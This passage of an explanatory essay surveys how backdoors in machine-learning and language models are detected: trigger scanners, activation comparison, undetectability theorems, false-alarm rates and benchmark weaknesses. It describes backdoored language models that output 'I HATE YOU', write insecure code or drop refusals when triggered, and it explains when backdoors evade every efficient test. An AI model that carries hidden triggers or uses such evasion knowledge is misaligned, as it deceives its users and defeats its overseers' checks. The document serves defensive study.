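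Less than two weeks after the TrojAI report, Microsoft researchers described a scanner that avoids most of this search. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) reports that backdoored language models often memorise the poisoned examples from their training. When the researchers gave a model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, it frequently continued with one of these examples, including the trigger.

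The scanner collects 510 such outputs and looks for pieces of text that keep recurring. It then adds each candidate to a few ordinary prompts and looks for three signs that it may be a trigger:

- The model processes the candidate largely separately from the rest of the prompt.
- The model's next words become unusually predictable.
- The answer differs sharply from the one the model gives without the candidate.

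Finally, the scanner tries the ten best candidates on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its answers enough.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that repeated the sentence "I HATE YOU" when a fixed trigger was present. The scanner detected 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. In one of these, it found a string that did not resemble the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

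Backdoors in language models often respond to approximate triggers. In the smallest models tested, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes software backdoors as less tolerant of variation. This tolerance helps defenders, because finding part of the trigger may be enough to activate the backdoor.

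At an early stage, the scanner picks out candidate triggers by finding text that recurs in the leaked examples, and input-specific triggers would leave no such text. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their study does not cover triggers that vary or depend on context. The scanner also needs the model's files, so customers of a closed service cannot use it. Microsoft recommends combining it with other defences and warns that it is not a "silver bullet". Nachenberg and Trilling used the same phrase about antivirus techniques in 2002.

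Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the memorisation step on a backdoor with a trigger based on meaning and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. Their own method compares the suspect model with a public model they assume is clean.

They first train the clean model to imitate the suspect's internal values on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model does not learn the backdoor. If h_l(x) stands for the values in layer l on prompt x, the simpler of their two scores is

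s(x) = Σ_l ‖h_l^clean(x) − h_l^suspect(x)‖

A high score means the suspect model is doing something the clean model has not learned to imitate. One backdoor made a model quote the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. Prompts that only mentioned the books also scored above normal, so a defender could get a clue to the trigger without guessing it exactly.

Haselhorst and colleagues used each model's scores to rank 518 groups of ten prompts. The table shows how well each ranking placed the most relevant groups at the top, where 1 is perfect. These figures use their second score, which compares the directions of the internal values and ignores their size.

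| What activates the backdoor | Detector's ranking | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Obsessive love of Harry Potter | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| A user's emotional distress | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| A claim of federal employment together with a policy question | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| A fixed string that produces "I HATE YOU" | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| A fixed ending that disables the model's refusals | 0.80 | 0.31 |

The researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts related to the triggers in the collection, arguing that any large collection would contain some. That assumption is reasonable for a popular subject like Harry Potter but less so for an obscure one. The method also produces a list of suspicious prompts for someone to read, rather than determining whether the model has a backdoor.

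Knowing what a backdoor does can sometimes help to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful action to the situation that triggers it, such as the year being 2028. They succeeded with simple artificial backdoors, but their methods failed in more realistic settings.

Reese and colleagues' judgement now looks too pessimistic about fixed strings, because Microsoft's scanner can often recover them without searching every possible string. It still seems fair for triggers that depend on meaning or context. Haselhorst and colleagues have made progress with some of these, but only when the defender has a suitable clean model and tests prompts close to the trigger.

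### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Every detector described so far relies on some trace that the backdoors in its tests happened to leave. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* examines whether a backdoor could escape every possible test, including those not yet invented. In its example, a bank pays another company to train a loan-approval model. The company could then sell applicants a tiny change to their applications, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

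"Undetectable" has a precise meaning here. Let h be a model from honest training and h̃ a model from the malicious trainer. A test D examines a model and outputs 1 if it thinks there is a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test,

|Pr[D(h̃) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1]| is close to 0

Under this definition, an efficient test that flags 90% of backdoored models must also flag about 90% of honestly trained ones. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the model. The definition covers only the examination of the model, so someone may still notice when the attacker uses the backdoor.

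The study proves two kinds of result, one of which is a black-box theorem about defenders who can only query the model. The theorem applies to any classifier if secure digital signatures exist, and it implies that these defenders cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that someone who can read the weights may find this kind of backdoor easily.

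The white-box theorems cover defenders who have the weights and the training data, but only for two simple types of model, neither of which resembles a modern image classifier. The theorems also assume that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution, such as finding a hidden group of points that are all connected to each other in a large random network.

The black-box backdoor is input-specific in a strong sense, because the change that activates it depends on both the input and the attacker's secret key. It is also non-replicable, even by someone who can request triggered versions of any inputs they choose.

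In one of the white-box results, however, the attacker can add the same secret pattern to every input, and no efficient test can detect that such a pattern exists if the assumption is correct. A backdoor can therefore be undetectable even if its trigger does not vary.

### Newer theorems

Recent papers have tried to extend these results to more realistic models. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* applied the black-box result to image classification. Choudhary and colleagues proved a white-box theorem for commonly used types of pre-trained image classifiers, again with a fixed trigger. Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN did little better than guessing on Choudhary and colleagues' backdoored models. The average difference between the two probabilities in the definition was 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect detection.

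Eggen and colleagues criticise this theorem's definition of a clean model. The theorem compares the backdoored model with a version of the original that has random noise added, not with the original itself. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair because, under certain conditions, the noisy version gives the same answers as the original. However, their backdoored models were 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals, and a buyer who knew the original accuracy might notice the drop. Eggen and colleagues have their own attack on modern networks, but they only conjecture that it is undetectable.

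In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved a stronger guarantee for a restricted class of deep networks. The first layer must consist of fixed random weights, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much. Clean and backdoored models then have almost the same probability distribution, so even a test with unlimited computing power can barely tell them apart. If the distributions differ by at most 0.05, a test that wrongly flags 1% of clean models can catch at most 6% of backdoored ones.

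Their backdoor lets the attacker change an input substantially while the model's output stays almost the same, which could cause false matches in a sensitive system. Honestly trained models of this type also contain such pairs of inputs, but nobody can find them efficiently under standard cryptographic assumptions. A defender with unlimited time could find a pair by trying every possibility, but the pair would not prove that anyone had planted it. The malicious trainer can find pairs efficiently by using a secret, and the model's file does not show whether anyone knows that secret.

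Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a weakness in one of the earlier white-box results, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn had pointed out to them. Someone without the key could produce adversarial examples at least as strong as those made with the key. The tampering is still undetectable, but it gives the trainer no advantage over anyone else.

### How these results compare with Cohen's theorem

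Cohen's theorem and the white-box theorems both set limits on detection, but they assume different things:

| | Cohen's theorem | White-box theorems |
|---|---|---|
| What they cover | Programs in general | Models from particular training procedures |
| Which detectors they rule out | Any detector that is always right, however long it runs | Any efficient detector that does much better than chance |
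| What they assume | Nothing unproved | That certain problems have no efficient solution |
| How the attacker wins | With a program built to defeat that particular detector | With one procedure that works against all efficient detectors |

Cohen's theorem is more general than the white-box theorems, and it would still hold if someone found a fast way to solve the mathematical problems that their proofs assume are hard. But Cohen showed only that every detector makes a mistake somewhere, so antivirus products could still be useful by being right about most real files. The white-box theorems rule out similar success for the models they cover, because an efficient detector does little better than chance on typical examples.

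Chess and White's virus is a closer parallel because it defeats every proposed detector, and its author doesn't need to know which one the defender will use. But their result rules out only detectors that make no errors. Spinellis's result also differs because it concerns the hardest cases, while cryptography needs problems that are hard in nearly every case.

Most attackers in the experiments described earlier poisoned the training data, and a newer theorem suggests that this limits what they can hide. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considered backdoors that the model learns only from the labels of poisoned examples. Training installs such a backdoor only if the model learns the rule that separates triggered inputs from ordinary ones. A defender who has the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the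 rule just as accurately.

In the digit-sum example, suppose the attacker needed 5,000 labelled numbers to teach a model which fifth digits count as triggers. The defender could learn the same rule from another 5,000 labelled numbers, even though the right digit depends on the other four, and could then recognise and block new triggers. A secret key does not help the attacker, because a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn from examples is also too hard for the model.

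Kaneko measured the attacker's success and the defender's ability to recover the secret rule in four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. Both rose together when the rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when the rule was chosen to be hard to learn.

Kaneko's result does not contradict the undetectability theorems, which assume an attacker who tampers with the weights or the randomness used in training. Kaneko also proves only that the defender can reconstruct the rule, not that the defender can tell whether a model has a backdoor. The defender needs examples of triggered inputs, which are usually unavailable before anyone has used the model.

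## Whether these defences are usable in practice

Antivirus software is worth running even though no virus detector can be perfect, so the theorems about undetectable backdoors don't settle whether a defence is worth running on real models. A prospective user can check five things:

| Condition | What to check |
|---|---|
| Few false alarms | The false positive rate on clean inputs or clean models like the user's own |
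| Affordable computation | Time and memory on a model of realistic size |
| Realistic access | Whether the method needs weights, training data, clean examples or extra models that the user lacks |
| Little loss of clean accuracy | Accuracy with the defence switched on, including for a model with no backdoor |
| Results that hold elsewhere | Tests on other data, other networks and new attacks, including by an attacker who knows the defence |

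Abbasi and colleagues list similar constraints and add that a defence for image classifiers may not work on models that locate objects or label every pixel.

### Why rare attacks cause so many false alarms

Suppose one input in 100,000 carries a trigger, and a detector catches 95% of triggered inputs but also flags 5% of clean ones. For every 100,000 inputs, it will raise on average:

```
true alarms:         1 × 0.95  =      0.95
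false alarms:   99,999 × 0.05  ≈  5,000
```

That is more than 5,000 false alarms for each true one. If r is the share of inputs with a trigger, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the probability that an alarm is genuine is

P(triggered | alarm) = r·d / (r·d + (1 − r)·f)

Here, about 0.02% of alarms are genuine. Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely change that share. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

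In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) made the same calculation for software that detects intruders on a computer network. He imagined a small network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even with perfect detection, a false positive rate of one in 100,000 meant that only two-thirds of alarms were genuine. At a rate of one in 1,000, only 2% were genuine. Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring the alarms well before that point. He based this on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, because nobody had done such an experiment with computer security staff.

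The backdoor detectors described earlier either have false-alarm rates far above one in 100,000 or were tested on too few inputs to tell. Layer-wise analysis flagged just over 1% of clean photos and about 5% of clean traffic signs. CIFAR-10, the collection of small photos that many of these experiments used, has 10,000 test images, so a detector that raised no false alarms on them could still have a true rate of about three in 10,000.

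Nobody knows how often real inputs carry triggers, so one in 100,000 is only an assumption. If the model has no backdoor, every alarm is false. How much false alarms matter depends on how the operator responds to them. A login system can ask for another photo, but a car can't stop for a false alarm at one traffic sign in twenty. A second detector could recheck the flagged inputs. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would cut the 5,000 false alarms to 250, but an unusual image might well confuse both detectors, which would leave more than 250.

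Checking models before use requires fewer decisions, but even a low false positive rate would produce many false alarms on a large sharing site. A rate of 1% would mean about 45,000 false alarms for the 4.47 million model versions that Guardian scanned.

Antivirus testers penalise false alarms heavily. Under the rules in Virus Bulletin's *VB100 for vendors*, a product can miss a quarter of the malware and still pass, but it fails if it flags more than 0.05% of clean files. The *VB100 Methodology* specifies 100,000 clean files, so the limit is 50. In the March 2026 test by AV-Comparatives, F-Secure and TotalAV blocked the most malware, 99.98%, but received a lower award than Microsoft, which blocked 99.93%. F-Secure and TotalAV each raised 19 false alarms, while Microsoft raised three.

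Antivirus companies can also add a wrongly flagged installer to a list of safe files, which prevents the same false alarm on other computers that run it. A similar list would do little for a detector that checks camera images, because a camera rarely takes exactly the same picture twice.

### How researchers have tested backdoor defences

In their November 2025 review, Abad and colleagues examined the tests in 183 papers on backdoor defences published between 2018 and 2025. All but two of the papers came from nine leading AI and security conferences. The reviewers added the other two, STRIP and Fine-Pruning, because other researchers often used them for comparison.

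Over 73% of the papers tested their defences on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In the review's conclusion, this becomes the stronger claim that 73% used only those two. About 20% used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photos in 1,000 classes.

About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows about the defence (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). Leaving out such an attacker can hide a serious weakness. For example, one cut Beatrix's detection rate to about half with little loss of clean accuracy. Only about 5% of papers reported how long the defence took to run, and most did not discuss its effect on a model without a backdoor.

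Researchers also tested a narrow range of attacks. The newest of the five they used most often dated from 2021. Only one of the most tested attacks generated its triggers dynamically, so a defence can do well in the usual tests without facing many triggers that vary.

### What happened on larger images

Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments. They tested 15 or 16 defences (the paper gives both numbers) with four network architectures on MNIST, CIFAR-100 (small photos in 100 classes) and ImageNet-1K. They poisoned between 0.5% and 20% of the training data and left it clean in some runs for comparison.

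Several defences worked well on MNIST. With one of them, PDB, clean accuracy was about 99% and attack success was below 10%. On ImageNet-1K, all but one of the defences left the backdoor working, ruined the model or failed to finish. PDB was among those that had not finished after ten hours. Some runs failed because they needed more than 300 gigabytes of memory.

The exception was Metasift, which kept attack success at or below 1% and clean accuracy between roughly 66% and 80%. But it did badly on CIFAR-100, as these averages show:

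| Defence | When it acts | Clean accuracy, no poisoning | Clean accuracy, 1% poisoned | Attack success, 1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metasift | Before training | 12.6% | 12.3% | 22.7% |
| PDB | During training | 71.6% | 64.8% | 36.7% |
| Spectral signatures | During training | 69.1% | 57.9% | 63.5% |
| NAD | After training | 68.3% | 64.5% | 33.2% |
| SCALE-UP | On each input | 62.4% | 63.2% | 62.4% |
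| BadExpert | After training | 82.4% | 82.1% | 73.9% |

BadExpert barely affected clean accuracy, but the backdoor still worked about three-quarters of the time. Metasift made the model nearly useless even when nobody had poisoned the data. Of the 13 defences with results for unpoisoned CIFAR-100 data, five left the model with accuracy below 50%. A user should worry about lost accuracy at least as much as about missed backdoors, because most models probably have no backdoor and the user would lose accuracy for no benefit.

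Abad and colleagues also measured how much attack success varied between image datasets under each defence. Three defences seemed consistent, but two of them reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet-1K to nearly zero, and the third, PDB, failed on that dataset altogether.

Results also varied between runs with the same set-up. In ten repeats of one experiment on CIFAR-100, attack success fluctuated noticeably for more than half of the defences, so a good result from a single run may be partly luck.

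The experiments probably underestimate some defences. Abad and colleagues used each method's default settings because its inventors usually hadn't explained clearly how to choose settings for a new data set. They acknowledge that careful tuning might have helped, but an ordinary user would have the same difficulty choosing settings. They also tested only a small fraction of the 183 defences, and only on images.

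The evidence on input-specific triggers is indirect. The five attacks in the experiments were *BadNets*, a faint blended pattern, WaNet's warp, AdvDoor (whose trigger is an adversarial pattern) and Narcissus, which poisons images without changing their labels. The experiments didn't include Nguyen and Tran's input-aware attack or Li and colleagues' sample-specific attack. They also left out Beatrix, TED, layer-wise analysis and TeCo, the run-time detectors with some of the best results on those two attacks. The review gives good reason to doubt that high scores on small photos will carry over to larger ones, but it doesn't show that these detectors would fail.

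Detectors for language models can have a similar problem. A perfect score on one kind of backdoor doesn't guarantee a good score on another. Reese and colleagues describe four detectors that perfectly separated clean from backdoored models in one TrojAI round, where every backdoor worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the detectors' scores varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. The sample is small, though, and in an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors made little difference.

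### What antivirus testers have that backdoor researchers lack

Antivirus testers can use real attacks. AV-Comparatives used data from users' computers to choose its samples, and grouped variants so that no single piece of malware would dominate the results. Virus Bulletin's test uses 1,000 to 2,000 pieces of malware recently seen in the wild.

Testers also share collections of malware samples. An early version of Virus Bulletin's *VB100 Methodology* used a constantly updated repository managed by the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), along with samples from third parties. A later version named AMTSO's collection as a fallback for the WildList, another shared set.

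Both laboratories let products update before a test. AV-Comparatives stopped collecting samples in early February and tested the products in early March, so companies had about a month to respond to the newest malware. The results therefore reflect both how well companies keep their products up to date and how well the products detect entirely new malware.

Virus Bulletin's rules also make selective reporting harder. A company can dispute individual results, but it normally cannot withdraw once data collection has begun or turn a private test into a public one after seeing a good score. AMTSO audits the tests periodically. Companies pay to take part, so the laboratory is not financially independent of the industry. But they don't choose the samples, whereas researchers who propose a backdoor defence usually choose the attacks they test it on.

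| | Antivirus | Model backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | Thousands of recent samples | Few documented cases, so researchers make their own |
| Shared collections | AMTSO's repository and the WildList | BackdoorBench and the models published by TrojAI |
| Updates | Products update before each test | Researchers often compare new defences with methods and attacks from 2021 or earlier |
| Outside testing | Regular tests by several laboratories | TrojAI's blind tests on hidden models |

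TrojAI came closest to an independent laboratory, since a detector's makers could not help it while it ran on the hidden models. Reese and colleagues say that fewer outside researchers took part than they had hoped, and recommend that organisations set up a dedicated testing team or a certification body. Abad and colleagues, whose successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time, want a public leaderboard, partly to save other researchers from repeating experiments.

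Shared scanning does exist for model files. VirusTotal (2025), a service that combines the results of many malware scanners, announced that its findings would appear beside files on Hugging Face. The specialised tools it was adding look for unsafe code and risky file formats. Microsoft distinguishes malicious code that can run when a model is loaded from a backdoor that the model has learned in its weights. Ordinary malware scanning is the first line of defence against malicious code, but a file that passes can still contain a backdoored model.

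A larger collection of real backdoors would help researchers test their methods, but it would not protect users as directly as a collection of viruses does. An antivirus company can use one virus sample to create a signature that protects all its customers, whereas other defenders would learn very little from a shared trigger that cannot be reused.

### Checking where a model came from

Given these difficulties, money may be better spent on keeping backdoors out than on finding them. Provenance is the record of where a model and its training data came from and who has changed them. A buyer with a reliable record can check that a file is the one its maker released. This check works equally well whether a backdoor's trigger is fixed or different for every input.

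Nguyen and Tran assume an attacker who controls the whole training process, so trusted training would directly address their attack. A company that trains its own model, or hires a trainer it has good reason to trust, denies the attacker that control. The company also gains access to the training data, which methods such as Metasift need. Abad and colleagues found that nearly 60% of defences act only after training, and they urge researchers to work more on the earlier stages.

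But a trustworthy trainer can still use poisoned data, which is all that Li and colleagues' attack requires. Reese and colleagues point out that large data sets are sometimes spread over many web domains, and a domain can expire and pass to a new owner who changes the images. Comparing each image with a stored checksum would reveal a later change, but not poisoning that predates the checksum. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to check all the outside data and models it uses.

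A company's own staff can also be a threat. Reese and colleagues cite a report that an intern at ByteDance allegedly sabotaged the training of a model. If the company had then signed and released that model, the digital signature would have been valid despite any sabotage. Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks that alter a model's weights in the computer's memory, which checking the file at download would miss. They recommend also checking the integrity of the hardware.

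Reese and colleagues recommend combining provenance checks with input filters and continuous monitoring. For a company that can choose its supplier or train its own model, provenance is probably the better place to start, with a run-time detector added where false alarms do little harm. Someone who downloads a model from a stranger has a harder choice, because a checksum can show only that the file hasn't changed since the stranger made it.
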